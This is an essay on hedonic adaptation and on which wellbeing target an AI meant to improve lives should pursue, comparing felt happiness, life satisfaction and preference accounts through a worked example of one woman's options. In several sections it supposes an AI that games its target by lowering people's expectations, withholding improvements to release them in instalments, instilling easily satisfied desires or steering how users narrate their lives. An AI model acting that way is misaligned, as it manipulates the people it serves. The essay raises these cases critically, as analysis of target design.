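# What an AI meant to improve human wellbeing should target, given that people adapt

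## Adaptation, reference points and the idea of a welfare target

Hedonic adaptation is the tendency for a lasting change in circumstances to affect people's feelings less over time. People who get a larger salary, or lose the use of a limb, usually feel the change most at the start. A year later the feeling is weaker, even though the salary or injury is the same. Psychologists and economists have argued for half a century about how much people adapt. The question has recently become a practical one for designers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, some of whom want their systems to improve people's lives as well as answer questions and finish tasks.

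Suppose an AI improves someone's circumstances, and her happiness rises but then falls back over some months to about where it was. Whether the AI succeeded depends on what its designers wanted. If they wanted her to be permanently happier, it failed. If they wanted her to have more good experience over her life, she gained several months of it. If they wanted her to be healthy, or to have the things she cares about, her happiness alone can't show whether it succeeded. From here on, an AI's *target* means whatever its designers build or train it to bring about.

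### Getting used to things

*Hedonic Adaptation* (Frederick and Loewenstein, 1999), the standard review of the older research, uses the term for any process that weakens the emotional force of good or bad circumstances. Some of these processes are bodily. A foul smell becomes less unpleasant because the nose registers it less. Others are changes of interest or attention. A person who can no longer walk may take up Scrabble in place of tennis, and then the lost mobility matters less to her. Frederick and Loewenstein suggest that adaptation protects the body from the damage prolonged fear or stress can do, and keeps people alert to changes near their present situation, which are often the ones they can do something about.

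Their example of a prisoner depends on reference dependence, the idea that people judge an outcome more by whether it is a gain or a loss from some reference point than by its absolute level. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave this idea its best-known form in 1979, in a theory of choice called prospect theory. Their curve of value has its zero at the reference point. It rises with gains but flattens as they grow, so a second hundred dollars adds less than the first. It falls with losses and flattens there too. The curve is also steeper for losses than for gains, a property called loss aversion, so losing a hundred dollars hurts more than winning a hundred pleases.

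A man used to freedom who is put in a seven-foot cell starts far out on the flat part of the loss side of the curve, so miserable that a nine-foot cell looks hardly better. Later his reference point moves to the seven-foot cell. He now feels roughly neutral and wants the nine-foot cell much more, because it is a gain close to zero, where the curve is steep. Adaptation has made him both happier and keener on improvement. Frederick and Loewenstein distinguish this shift from desensitisation, in which the whole curve flattens and the man stops caring much about any change. An outsider who looked only at how miserable he felt could easily confuse the two.

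The claim that people eventually adapt to any change in their circumstances comes from Brickman and Campbell (1971), who compared emotion with the senses in *Hedonic Relativism and Planning the Good Society*. As Sprangers and Schwartz (2008) retell the argument in *Reflections on changeability versus stability of health-related quality of life*, people soon stop noticing a new perfume or a bad aftershave, and they likewise drift back to a neutral state after their circumstances change. This idea became known as the "hedonic treadmill", and a later study of lottery winners and accident victims by Brickman and two colleagues made it famous. If the idea is right, people can't permanently raise their own happiness, and governments can't permanently raise everyone's.

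Later versions include a set point, or baseline, which is the level of happiness a person is said to return to after events. Sprangers and Schwartz describe it as the expected value within a range determined by the person's genes and personality. The baseline need not be neutral. They cite work by the psychologist Ed Diener and colleagues, who concluded that most people are happy most of the time and that baselines differ from person to person.

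Reference points shift with social comparison as well as with time. People judge their own situation by that of others, so a colleague's promotion can suddenly make a person's salary feel smaller. In *Explaining happiness*, the economist Richard Easterlin (2003) argued that a rise in income brings no lasting rise in happiness because adaptation and comparison both offset it. But he read the surveys as showing that marriage, divorce and serious disability do have lasting effects.

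### A small model

A few lines of arithmetic show what adaptation implies and what it does not. Let *x* stand for a person's circumstances, *r* for her reference point and *b* for her baseline. Then

happiness = *b* + (*x* − *r*)

and in each period the reference point closes a fraction *k* of the gap:

next period's *r* = *r* + *k*(*x* − *r*)

Frederick and Loewenstein give a similar formula as the common way of modelling adaptation, with their "adaptation level" in place of *r*. If *k* is 0 she never adapts, and if *k* is 1 she has adapted fully by the next period. The table gives her happiness above baseline in two cases. In both, *k* = 0.5 and she starts at *x* = *r*, so her happiness begins at her baseline.

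| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circumstances rise by 10, once and permanently | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Circumstances rise by 1 every period | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.88 | 1.94 | 2 |

After the single rise, her happiness returns to where it began, as the treadmill idea predicts. But the extra happiness along the way (10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on) adds up to 20. The total is the size of the rise divided by *k*, so with slower adaptation, at *k* = 0.1, the same improvement would add up to 100. She can therefore adapt completely and still benefit a lot, and the speed of adaptation matters as much as the level she returns to.

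Steady growth can keep her happiness above baseline. Once the gap reaches 2, adaptation removes 1 each period and growth adds 1 back, so her happiness stays 2 above baseline for as long as the growth lasts. After a hundred periods her circumstances have improved by 100, but she is still only 2 above baseline. If the growth stops, this gain fades like any other.

Without loss aversion, a temporary improvement adds nothing to total happiness. Each period's extra happiness is the gap, which equals that period's movement in the reference point *r* divided by *k*. Total extra happiness over any stretch of time is therefore the overall movement in *r* divided by *k*. If the AI gives her 10 and later takes it away, *r* ends where it started, so she gains 20 in happiness and then loses 20. If losses counted double, she would finish 20 worse off than if the AI had left her alone.

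Frederick and Loewenstein's worked example has the same property. A good thing, such as a salesman's daily encyclopedia sales, has held at 3, and over one week it runs 3, 5, 12, 4, 5, 5, 5. With *k* = 0.5, the feelings run 0, +2, +8, −4, −1, −0.5, −0.25. Five sales feel good on Tuesday but bad on Friday because Wednesday's twelve came in between. If sales then hold at 5, the feelings add up to 4 in the long run, because the lower feelings after Wednesday cancel that day's extra pleasure. A plain rise from 3 to 5 without the windfall would have produced the same total.

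Real people don't fit this formula exactly, and Frederick and Loewenstein list several reasons. Adaptation to improvements may be faster than adaptation to deteriorations, which would require two values of *k*. Some reference points hardly move. Russian émigrés who lost their fortunes in 1917, for example, apparently judged their later circumstances against their old wealth for the rest of their lives. People also adapt to what they expect, and prisoners often find the last days of a sentence the most frustrating. Some things, like a disliked roommate, get worse with exposure. And many experiences, such as eating an average pizza, are pleasant without any favourable comparison. To allow for this, Frederick and Loewenstein add a constant to their formula. Here *b* takes the place of that constant, although it describes the person rather than the experience.

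### Three accounts of wellbeing

The model adds up happiness, but whether happiness is the right thing to add up is a philosophical question. In philosophy, wellbeing means what is "non-instrumentally or ultimately good for a person" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Well-Being*). The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) makes the usual contrast with wealth, which is valuable only for what it leads to. Most philosophers classify accounts of wellbeing as Parfit (1984) did in *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best*.

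Hedonism holds that a life goes well to the extent that it is happy, and hedonists usually define happiness as the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience. Other things matter only through their effect on experience. A hedonic target for an AI is therefore how good or bad people's experience feels over time.

Desire theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Many versions count only the desires she would have if she were informed and had thought about it. The matching preference target is what people want or choose, or would want if informed.

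Objective-list theories hold that some things are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Common examples are health, knowledge and friendship, which an AI with an objective-list target would try to supply. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for AI that supports human flourishing, counts a fourth family, perfectionism, which holds that the good life consists in exercising human capacities excellently. As a target, perfectionism is much like an objective list that includes virtue and skill. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* calls Parfit's division standard but argues for a more expansive classification.

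Life satisfaction, a person's overall rating of her life, usually from 0 to 10, is hard to place in this scheme. Laukkonen and colleagues class it as hedonism. *Life satisfaction and its discontents* argues that life satisfaction theories are really global desire theories, concerned with what a person wants for her life as a whole. The second classification seems better, because a rating is a judgement and can differ from how the person feels. Sprangers and Schwartz imagine a patient who considers her quality of life very good despite chemotherapy but also reports that she felt lousy yesterday. She need not be confused, since she is answering two different questions. In practice, though, happiness researchers use satisfaction ratings and reports of feeling side by side, often using the same word for both.

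That habit makes it easy to confuse a target with its measure, which is whatever people use to track progress towards it. A satisfaction rating can be either. A hedonist may use ratings as rough evidence about feeling and drop them when better evidence is available, whereas someone who believes that a life goes well when the person living it judges that it does will target the rating itself, or at least the sincere judgement behind it. A measure can be far from the target. In the model, a survey in the first period after the permanent rise finds a benefit of 10 and one in the fifth period finds 0.63, while the total benefit is 20. The later answer may also fall because of scale shift, in which the person has changed what she means by a seven.

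### What a target looks like in an AI

An AI can have a target even if no one has written down a theory of wellbeing, because the target is often implicit in the training signal, the score that training pushes the system to increase. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method for chatbots, raters compare candidate answers and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object that this rewards approval at the end of the turn, even when the person has come for help with a marriage or a hard decision. Adaptation is one reason they give for concern, since a system that optimises for momentary boosts may bring no sustained improvement. In the terms of the model, the rater scores only the first period. Anderson and colleagues would rather measure regret, clarity or progress towards goals days or weeks later.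 They admit that such signals are sparse and noisy, and that it is hard to work out which of many replies produced the result.

Developers can also state a target in a written specification and train the system to follow it, as Anthropic does with its Claude models. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask Claude to attend to users' immediate wants and final goals, to respect their right to decide matters within their own lives, and to give appropriate weight to their "long-term flourishing". They treat reliance on Claude as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Read as a theory of wellbeing, this is a mixture. Endorsement on reflection belongs to an informed-preference view, while flourishing sounds more like an objective list, and the text leaves the weighing to judgement. OpenAI writes in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that its own specification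 opens with what it is "trying to optimize for at the system level", which is to empower developers and users, prevent serious harm, and keep OpenAI's licence to operate. These goals do not mention wellbeing by name, and empowering people is probably closest to a preference target.

The choice of target matters most when it is the goal of a system that plans far ahead. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) define such assistants as agents that plan and carry out sequences of actions on a user's behalf. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) recalls a more extreme proposal, from a 2002 book by Hibbard, to program a future superintelligence to maximise human happiness. It also recalls the obvious question of how that program would judge its own success. Adaptation makes that question more pressing. A chatbot trained on approval affects a person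 one reply at a time, but a planner with years to work and a decent model of its user could act on every term in the formula. It could improve *x*, the user's circumstances, but it could also lower *r*, raise *b* or look for ways to slow *k*. Only the improvement in *x* is what people ordinarily mean by making someone's life better.

### One woman, one budget

We can compare the targets using a single case. An assistant looks after one woman's interests, and its budget allows it to do only one of four things: get her a pay rise, relieve her chronic pain, restore the hand function she lost years ago and no longer misses, or pay for training that teaches her to expect less from life.

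Suppose first that the pay rise, the restored hand and the training each open a gap of 10 between her circumstances and her reference point. The pay rise then gives her happiness of 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, as before, for a total of 20. Restoring her hand gives the same total. She feels no lack now because her reference point fell long ago to match her reduced abilities, but an operation would raise *x* above it, and she would enjoy the difference until she got used to having two good hands again. The training lowers *r* by 10 and leaves *x* unchanged. Her happiness rises by 10, then fades as her expectations move back up towards her actual circumstances, and the total is again 20.

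Pain relief may be different. If part of the badness of pain never enters the reference point, so that it keeps hurting however long she has had it, then relieving it works like a rise in *b*. A lasting gain of 2 per period would match the other options after ten periods and then overtake them. We would need evidence to know whether pain behaves like this and whether the other three fade at the same speed, as assumed here.

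She herself would ask for the pay rise and the pain relief. She would probably not think to ask for the hand, and she might be insulted by the offer of the training. The total reflects none of this. An assistant built to maximise it would be indifferent between the operation and the training, and would choose the training if it cost even slightly less per point of happiness.

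## Targeting how people feel or how satisfied they are

Targeting happiness looks unappealing if it produces an assistant that would lower a woman's expectations as readily as repair her hand. Hedonists have replies to this familiar kind of objection, and their positive case is stronger than the example suggests. Adaptation is part of that case, even though it seems to threaten it.

### The case for feeling

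In 1789 Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded utilitarianism, called pleasure and pain our "sovereign masters". He thought they explain what people do and determine what people ought to do, and that a pleasure counts for more the more intense it is and the longer it lasts. A century later, in *The Methods of Ethics*, Henry Sidgwick argued more carefully that only pleasure is good in itself. He thought that few people, after reflection, would still call things such as knowledge or beauty worth having if no conscious being ever benefited from them. He added that people ordinarily praise such things roughly in proportion to the happiness they produce, as one would expect if happiness were the reason for the praise. He counted as pleasure any feeling that a person finds desirable while having it, which includes absorption in a hard problem as well as enjoyment of a hot bath.

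In *Happiness* (2005), the economist Richard Layard made a modern version of the case for targeting how people feel. He argued that we can give a further reason why health or money matters, usually by describing life without it, but that feeling wretched seems to matter without any further reason. *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing*, an essay by AI researchers in The Gradient, surveys the rival theories of wellbeing, finds no winner, and settles on the view that human benefit must "ground out in the lived experience of humans".

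A hedonic target also picks up harms that people's choices do not reveal. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, imagine a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between them. The toasters have the same decision utility for him (the weight an outcome carries in his choices) but very different experienced utility (how an outcome feels while he lives through it). An assistant that learned only from his choices would have no reason to remove the toaster that shocks him.

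Layard treated adaptation as a guide to making people happier, though it looks like a problem for hedonists because it seems to put lasting happiness out of reach. If the pleasure of a bigger car fades within months and the pleasure of good company does not, then anyone who wants people to be happy knows where to spend the money. Which changes fade like the car is a question for the evidence on life events. The complaint that the car's benefit didn't last is already a hedonist one, because the car is unchanged and only the feeling has gone.

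### Adding up moments

Anyone who wants to target feeling over time has to say how moments add up. Kahneman (1999), in *Objective happiness*, starts from instant utility, which is how good or bad experience is at a given moment, and integrates it:

total utility of an episode = ∫ *u*(*t*) d*t*

objective happiness over a period = total utility ÷ length of the period

If someone spends forty minutes at +2 and twenty minutes at −1, the total is 60 and the average is +1. The result is "objective" only in that fixed rules determine how the numbers are added, since each number still measures the person's own feeling.

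The sum needs a real zero, which Kahneman and his co-authors defend by analogy with temperature. If a person puts one hand in warm water and the other in warmer water, after a while both hands feel neither hot nor cold. The water temperatures differ, but the neutral feeling is the same. On this account, adaptation changes which circumstances feel neutral but doesn't change the neutral feeling itself.

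The sum also gives every moment equal weight regardless of when it occurs, and treats its value as independent of the moments before and after it. Yesterday can affect today's mood, but once today's feeling has been measured, yesterday makes no further difference to how much that feeling counts. People who prefer a life that improves to one with the same moments in reverse order will reject this assumption.

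Asking people afterwards how an episode was would be much easier, but Kahneman and Riis argue in *Living, and thinking about it* that people are prone to error both in recalling their feelings and in combining them into an overall judgement. Kahneman and colleagues describe a study in which colonoscopy patients at a Toronto hospital rated their discomfort every 60 seconds. The procedures lasted 23 minutes on average and varied a lot, but their length had almost no correlation (0.03) with how bad the patients later judged them to be. The average of the discomfort at the worst moment and in the final moments predicted those judgements far better (0.67). In a later trial with 682 patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about an extra minute for a randomly chosen half. The extra minute was uncomfortable, though for many patients it was less painful than what came before. The half who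 had the extra minute remembered the whole procedure as less bad than the other patients did.

Suppose a patient rates their pain at 8 in each minute of a two-minute procedure. Adding a third minute at 4 raises the total pain from 16 to 20 but lowers the average of the peak and the end from 8 to 6. An assistant trained on ratings given afterward, which tend to follow the peak-end average, would add the minute. An assistant trained on the sum of feelings at each moment would not, unless the milder memory reduced the patient's dread before the next appointment by enough to outweigh the extra pain.

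Researchers measure momentary feelings through experience sampling, asking people at intervals during daily life how they feel. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) uses 1.7 million such reports from 33,391 employed American adults. Their phones prompted them, typically three times a day for several weeks, to answer "How do you feel right now?" on a continuous scale from very bad to very good. If the prompts come at representative moments, the average answer estimates Kahneman's average.

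Prompting one person to rate how she feels detects small changes poorly. Suppose her answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 20. Four weeks of prompts give 84 answers, and the standard error of their mean is about 2.2 points. If an assistant compares the four weeks before a change with the four weeks after, the standard error of the difference is about 3.1 points, so it would struggle to distinguish a real gain of five points from chance. It would need months of prompts, or it would have to infer her mood from what she writes, which language models can do with some caveats.

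Waiting months after a change to measure how people feel fits badly with how developers train AI systems. *Developing and evaluating a design method for positive artificial intelligence* (van der Maden, Lomas and Hekkert, 2024) describes the mismatch between slow changes in wellbeing and rapid AI optimisation as a fundamental constraint. A system that updates every day on its user's mood would have the same weakness as training on raters' approval, and would learn mostly from the first period after each change.

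### Four ways to raise the total

In the background model, happiness is *b* + (*x* − *r*), and *r* catches up with *x* at speed *k*. A planner whose only aim was to maximize total felt happiness could do four things.

As Layard advises, the AI could favour changes to which people adapt slowly. A gain of 3 that fades at *k* = 0.1 adds up to 30, while a gain of 10 that fades at *k* = 0.5 adds up to only 20.

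The AI could deliver gains in steps. Under the formula as it stands, ten rises of 1 produce the same total as one rise of 10, which is 20, only later. Steps produce a higher total if each extra unit of gain adds less feeling than the last, as on the curve from prospect theory. Suppose feeling is the square root of the gap, which is easy to calculate but exaggerates the value of very small gains. With *k* = 0.5, one rise of 10 then yields a total of 10.8, while ten rises of 1 yield 16.8. An AI managing someone's money would therefore have a reason to hold back improvements it could make today. It could even increase total feeling by taking something away all at once and returning it in instalments. If losses count double, as loss aversion suggests, the loss comes to 21.6 and outweighs the 16.8 from ten instalments, but small enough instalments would still outweigh the loss.

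The AI could lower the reference point, as the woman's training would, and repeat this whenever the effect wore off. At *k* = 0.5, lowering her expectations by 5 every period could keep her 10 above her baseline indefinitely, even if nothing else in her life changed. To do this honestly, the AI would have to improve her circumstances by 5 every period, forever.

An AI could instead raise the baseline that people's feelings return to after they adapt. Because this gain doesn't fade, even a small rise eventually adds up to more than any one-off improvement. Pain relief may be a benign example. People worry about cases such as a drug that lifts someone's mood whatever their circumstances.

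Critics of hedonic targets fear the last two levers because an AI could use either without improving anything in the person's life. Both are also likely to become easier to use as AI systems get better at persuasion and at designing drugs. Hedonists have a partial answer, which is that a woman who expects very little may stop looking for a doctor or a better job, and her circumstances then get worse. An AI that plans far enough ahead will take that harm into account. Hedonists can also point out that people willingly take antidepressants and practise Stoic exercises. But the sum that a hedonic target maximizes doesn't include willingness, so the target can't settle whether an AI may do these things to someone.

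### Satisfaction as a rival target

Kahneman was never a pure hedonist. *Back to Bentham?* restricts the theory to cases where "a separate value judgment designates experienced utility as a relevant criterion". In their preface to the 1999 volume that contains "Objective happiness", Kahneman, Diener and Schwarz propose that nations sample their citizens' pleasure and pain, but they deny that quality of life reduces to the balance of the two. In 2018 Kahneman told an interviewer that people do not really want to be happy but to be satisfied with their lives.

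The Canadian philosopher L. W. Sumner had already built a theory of welfare around satisfaction in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996). On this theory, a person's life goes well when she is authentically happy, meaning that her satisfaction with it is informed and autonomous. Her satisfaction is informed if it would survive her learning the facts that matter to her, and autonomous if it rests on her own values rather than on indoctrination or manipulation. Sumner considers a woman who is happy for years with a partner who, unknown to her, is unfaithful. He leaves it to her to decide, when she finds out, whether those years were worth little or her happiness still counts. Adding up her feelings moment by moment would not give her that authority. The theory also rules out the crudest use of the third lever, because satisfaction that an AI produces by quietly persuading someone to expect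 less is not autonomous.

Survey forms do not test for either condition, and the best-known policy use of life satisfaction accepts the ratings as given. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), its guidance on assessing public spending, defines the wellbeing-year, or WELLBY, as a one-point change in life satisfaction on a 0 to 10 scale for one person for one year. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) prices it at £13,000 in 2019 money, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. A programme that lifts satisfaction by 0.2 points is thus worth £2,600 per participant for each year the effect lasts, or £1,300 if it lasts six months. When an MP asked in June 2026 whether the Treasury would update this guidance, the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, pointed to the 2021 document and announced no revision, according to Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026). The 2021 guidance recommends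 no standard price for momentary feeling.

Because the unit includes time, it can reverse the ranking of two options. Suppose an AI can get someone one of two things. One raises her satisfaction by a point in the first year, but the effect halves every year after that. The other raises it by 0.3 points permanently.

| WELLBYs gained by the end of year | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
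| Gain that fades | 1.00 | 1.75 | 1.94 | 1.97 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| Smaller gain that lasts | 0.30 | 0.90 | 1.50 | 1.80 | 2.10 | 3.00 |

The lasting gain overtakes the fading one in total value in the seventh year, or in the eighth if the analyst discounts later years by 3.5 per cent a year. After ten years, without discounting, the lasting gain is worth about £39,000 and the fading one about £26,000. In a one-year trial, the fading gain would have looked more than three times as large. The Treasury tells analysts to allow for adaptation when they estimate how long an effect lasts, and warns them that not every effect fades.

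Satisfaction ratings can also give a different value from asking people what they would pay. The Treasury's worked example is a study for the water company Anglian Water, which compared the life satisfaction of customers who had been flooded with that of other customers. The WELLBY estimate for sewage flooding inside a home was about £145,000 per property, while a survey asking customers what they would pay to reduce the risk gave £101,500. The Treasury suggests that the difference is partly because one group had lived through a flood and the other was imagining one.

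### Where feeling and satisfaction part

Income has long been the standard example of the difference between how satisfied people are and how they feel. In 2010 Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton analysed more than 450,000 responses to a daily American survey. People's evaluations of their lives kept rising with income, but their reports of happiness levelled off at around $75,000 a year. Many readers concluded that more money keeps making people more satisfied but, above a certain point, stops making them happier.

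That conclusion has not held up. Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000*, used the phone reports and found that feeling improves by about the same amount with each doubling of income, both below and above $80,000. Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the phone data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. They found the levelling-off only among the least happy fifth or so of people, whose happiness rises with income up to about $100,000 and then hardly at all. Happiness rises steadily with income for people in the middle of the distribution, and among the happiest it rises faster above $100,000. The 2010 survey had asked yes-or-no questions about the previous day, and most people with high incomes gave the happiest possible answers, so it could identify the miserable but could not distinguish the content from the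 very happy.

The effect is also small. Median happiness differs by about five points out of 100 between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000. Income doubles roughly four times over that range, so each doubling goes with little more than one point. Killingsworth and colleagues also report that, in the 2010 data, a fourfold difference in income matters about as much as a weekend and less than a third as much as a headache. All of these figures compare richer people with poorer people, so they don't measure how someone's happiness changes after a raise.

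Comparisons between countries give a similar result. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Gärling (2026), in *Economic development and emotional well-being*, study nearly 178,000 people in 33 European countries, using questions with graded answers about the past week. A doubling of national income per head goes with 0.61 points more emotional wellbeing and 0.93 points more life satisfaction, each on a 0 to 10 scale. Satisfaction varies more between countries, and after standardising for that, income's link with emotional wellbeing is, if anything, the stronger of the two. Whether growth makes a country happier over the long run is a separate dispute, known as the Easterlin paradox. With national income held constant, emotional wellbeing was higher in 2012 and 2014 than in 2006 or 2023, but satisfaction showed no such pattern.

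So a designer should not choose between the targets on the old belief that money affects only satisfaction, but the choice still changes what an AI would do. A system that targets feeling would work on headaches, sleep and companionship, and would seldom pursue a promotion. It would probably ignore money for an unhappy person who already earns well. Killingsworth and his co-authors suggest that heartbreak, bereavement and depression may be among the miseries that high income does not relieve. A system that targets satisfaction would work on whatever a person considers when she judges her life as a whole, such as her career or whether she has done what she set out to do. It would also have its own shortcut, because it could raise her rating by steering how she tells the story of her life, with very little change to her days.

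### The experience machine

The best-known argument against hedonism comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagines a machine that can give people any experience they like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. While inside, they believe that everything is really happening. Nozick expected most readers to refuse to plug in for life. He argued that people want to do things, not just experience doing them, and that they want to be a certain sort of person and to have contact with a reality that people did not make. If life in the machine is more pleasant but worse for the person, then pleasure is not the only thing that is good for her. An AI that maximises felt happiness would have strong reason to build such a machine if it could.

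Hedonists reply first that a refusal proves little about wellbeing. People may refuse because they have children to look after, or because they don't trust the machine. Some of the reluctance also seems to come from reference dependence. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they were already in such a machine and could leave. When he told them nothing about their life outside, close to half chose to stay. If contact with reality mattered to people as much as Nozick supposed, far more of them should have left. This is a good reply, but the result also counts against hedonism. Someone who cared only about feeling would have no reason to swap a tolerable life for an unknown one, and about half of the students were willing to.

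Another reply amends the theory so that pleasure is still the only good but counts for more when its object is real. Pallies (2025), in *Hedonic Subjectivism*, discusses this version, which comes from the philosopher Fred Feldman. Pallies imagines a violinist who delights in the idea of an attentive audience but concentrates so hard on playing that she never learns whether anyone listened. On Feldman's version, her pleasure is worth more if they did. Similarly, 100 units of false pleasure from a machine are worth less than 60 units from real life if false pleasures count for less than 60 per cent as much as true ones. Pallies objects that critics of hedonism want to say that the audience's attention is itself good for her, rather than that it makes her pleasure worth more, and he builds his own view on that claim. An AI built on Feldman's version would also have to identify which of its user's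 pleasures rest on falsehoods, including any it had supplied through flattery.

Sumner's theory handles this case better. Satisfaction inside the machine depends on a false belief, so it counts only if the person would still endorse her life on learning the truth. A WELLBY calculation would count a ten from someone in the machine the same as any other ten. A convinced hedonist can accept the machine. A less certain one has good reason not to give a powerful system a target that ranks the machine as the best outcome, because if hedonism is wrong, there may be nobody left outside to notice the mistake.

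### Ranking the woman's four options

An assistant that targets felt happiness would put the woman's pain relief first if the pain does not fade. The comparison between income and headaches suggests that bodily discomfort strongly affects how people feel. The hand operation and the training still tie. The operation would rank higher if two good hands give her pleasures that do not depend on comparison, such as playing the piano, and lower if the training is cheaper. The pay rise comes last because the income findings suggest that a realistic rise would create a smaller gap than the background example assumed.

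An assistant that targets her satisfaction would probably start with the pain too, since the Treasury's review finds health consistently important to people's wellbeing. The pay rise moves up to second because she is likely to think about her finances when she judges her life as a whole, and the hand drops to third because she no longer thinks about it. Where the training ranks depends on whether the assistant targets her rating alone or authentic happiness. If it targets the rating alone, the training could come as high as second, because a lower standard of comparison raises her rating. For Sumner, the training counts only if she knows what it is for and takes it up for her own reasons, and a woman insulted by the offer is unlikely to do that.

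## Targeting what people prefer

An AI that targets preferences would start with what the woman would ask for and count her feelings only as much as she cares about them.

### Wants that leave mood alone

Parfit imagines a father who works hard to raise his children well, then goes into exile and never hears of them again. The education he chose makes one child unemployable, another has a breakdown, and another becomes a petty thief. He feels the same as he would if they had flourished, but he has unknowingly failed at being a successful parent, which was one of the things he most wanted. Someone who thinks his life went worse as a result must reject the idea that only feelings count. Parfit also borrows a real example from the philosopher James Griffin. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he would rather think in torment than be confusedly euphoric.

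These cases matter for adaptation because people can still want something after the feeling that came with getting it has faded. A mother whose son recovers from a serious illness may be elated for weeks, but a year later his health may no longer affect her mood. She would still refuse any sum of money to undo the recovery, so it still matters to her even though her feelings have adapted. Targeting preferences also gives an AI less reason to take some shortcuts. Persuading someone to expect less doesn't get her the pay rise she asked for, and someone who wants a real friend doesn't get one in an experience machine.

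The target needs some limit on which wants count. Parfit describes meeting a stranger who is thought to be dying, and strongly wanting the stranger to be cured. If the stranger is cured years later and Parfit never hears of it, it seems odd to say that Parfit's own life has improved. He therefore prefers to count only wants about one's own life, a view he calls the Success Theory. Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, thinks this excludes too much. A team's win seems good for a devoted fan, even though the fan's want is about the team rather than the fan's own life. Philosophers have not agreed on a solution.

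### Choices, statements and informed wants

An AI can look for preferences in what people choose (revealed preferences), what they say they want (stated preferences), or what they would want if they knew the relevant facts and had thought about them (informed preferences). The man with amnesia and two toasters reveals no preference between them and says, if asked, that he doesn't mind which he uses. But he would want one of them gone if he knew that it shocks him every morning.

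Revealed preferences are convenient because behaviour is plentiful, but an AI needs a theory of how people choose before it can read anything from their behaviour. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the usual one, Boltzmann rationality, which allows for some random error:

probability of choosing an option ∝ exp(*β* × its expected utility)

At *β* = 0 people choose at random, and the larger *β* is, the more reliably they choose what is best for them. With *β* = 1 and two options one unit of utility apart, a person picks the better one 73 per cent of the time. The formula assumes mistakes are random, but many human errors are systematic. In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) points out that a machine that assumed people were perfectly rational might watch someone lose at chess and conclude that he wanted to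 lose.

Targeting informed preferences avoids that inference but gives the AI more room to overrule people. Wright (2023), in *Humanity Compatible*, considers a patient who refuses a treatment because she fears the pain, though she knows the treatment would be better for her overall. An AI that puts her overall good ahead of her choice might decide that she "really" wants the treatment, and then push or trick her into it. Defenders can reply that she probably also has a strong preference against being pushed or tricked, which the AI should count too. Wright answers that even then the AI would treat her like a child who won't take her medicine, because it would see her decision only as an obstacle to her good. Following Kant, Wright wants an AI to respect her decision first, and then help with her fear.

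### The daily drug

Even an AI that knew all of someone's preferences would have to combine them. Parfit calls a theory summative if it adds up all of a person's desires, counting fulfilled ones as positive and unfulfilled ones as negative, in proportion to their strength. A global theory counts only preferences about a part of one's life considered as a whole, or about one's whole life.

In his test case, someone offers to inject you with a drug. From then on, you will wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but it becomes very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. You will always have plenty of the drug. The injection and its after-effects are also neither pleasant nor painful, and the rest of your life continues as before.

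Suppose the morning desire has a strength of 10, and your wish not to be an addict has a strength of 4 each day. The summative total rises by 6 a day, or 2,190 in a year, so by this theory the injection has done you a great deal of good. Parfit finds this implausible. He prefers the answer a global theory gives, which is that the injection is bad for you because you would rather not be addicted, both before and after you become an addict. He also considers ignoring any desire that a person would rather not have. That fails because someone in agony would rather not have the desire for the agony to stop, and that desire plainly counts.

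Heathwood doubts that the case is possible as Parfit describes it. You badly want the injection, you know you are getting it, and you still want it while you get it, yet you are supposed to feel no pleasure. On Parfit's own account of pleasure, an experience that you want while you are having it is pleasant. If we allow you the pleasure, the drug looks much like a harmless morning coffee, and much of the case's force comes from the word "addict". Heathwood also complains that Parfit never makes clear what a global desire is, since even the hope of becoming a philosopher is not about a whole life.

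I think Heathwood is right about the coffee.

The reply is less comforting when an AI with a summative target supplies the drug. It would have a reason to give people strong new desires that it can easily satisfy every day, whether or not they asked for them. A global target removes that reason, provided someone can identify which preferences are global.

### Why AI researchers chose preferences

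Preferences appeal to engineers partly because the mathematics already exists. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a single utility function can represent a person's preferences if they obey certain rules of consistency. For example, anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. A machine can maximise such a function, but it can't calculate anything from a phrase as general as "human values".

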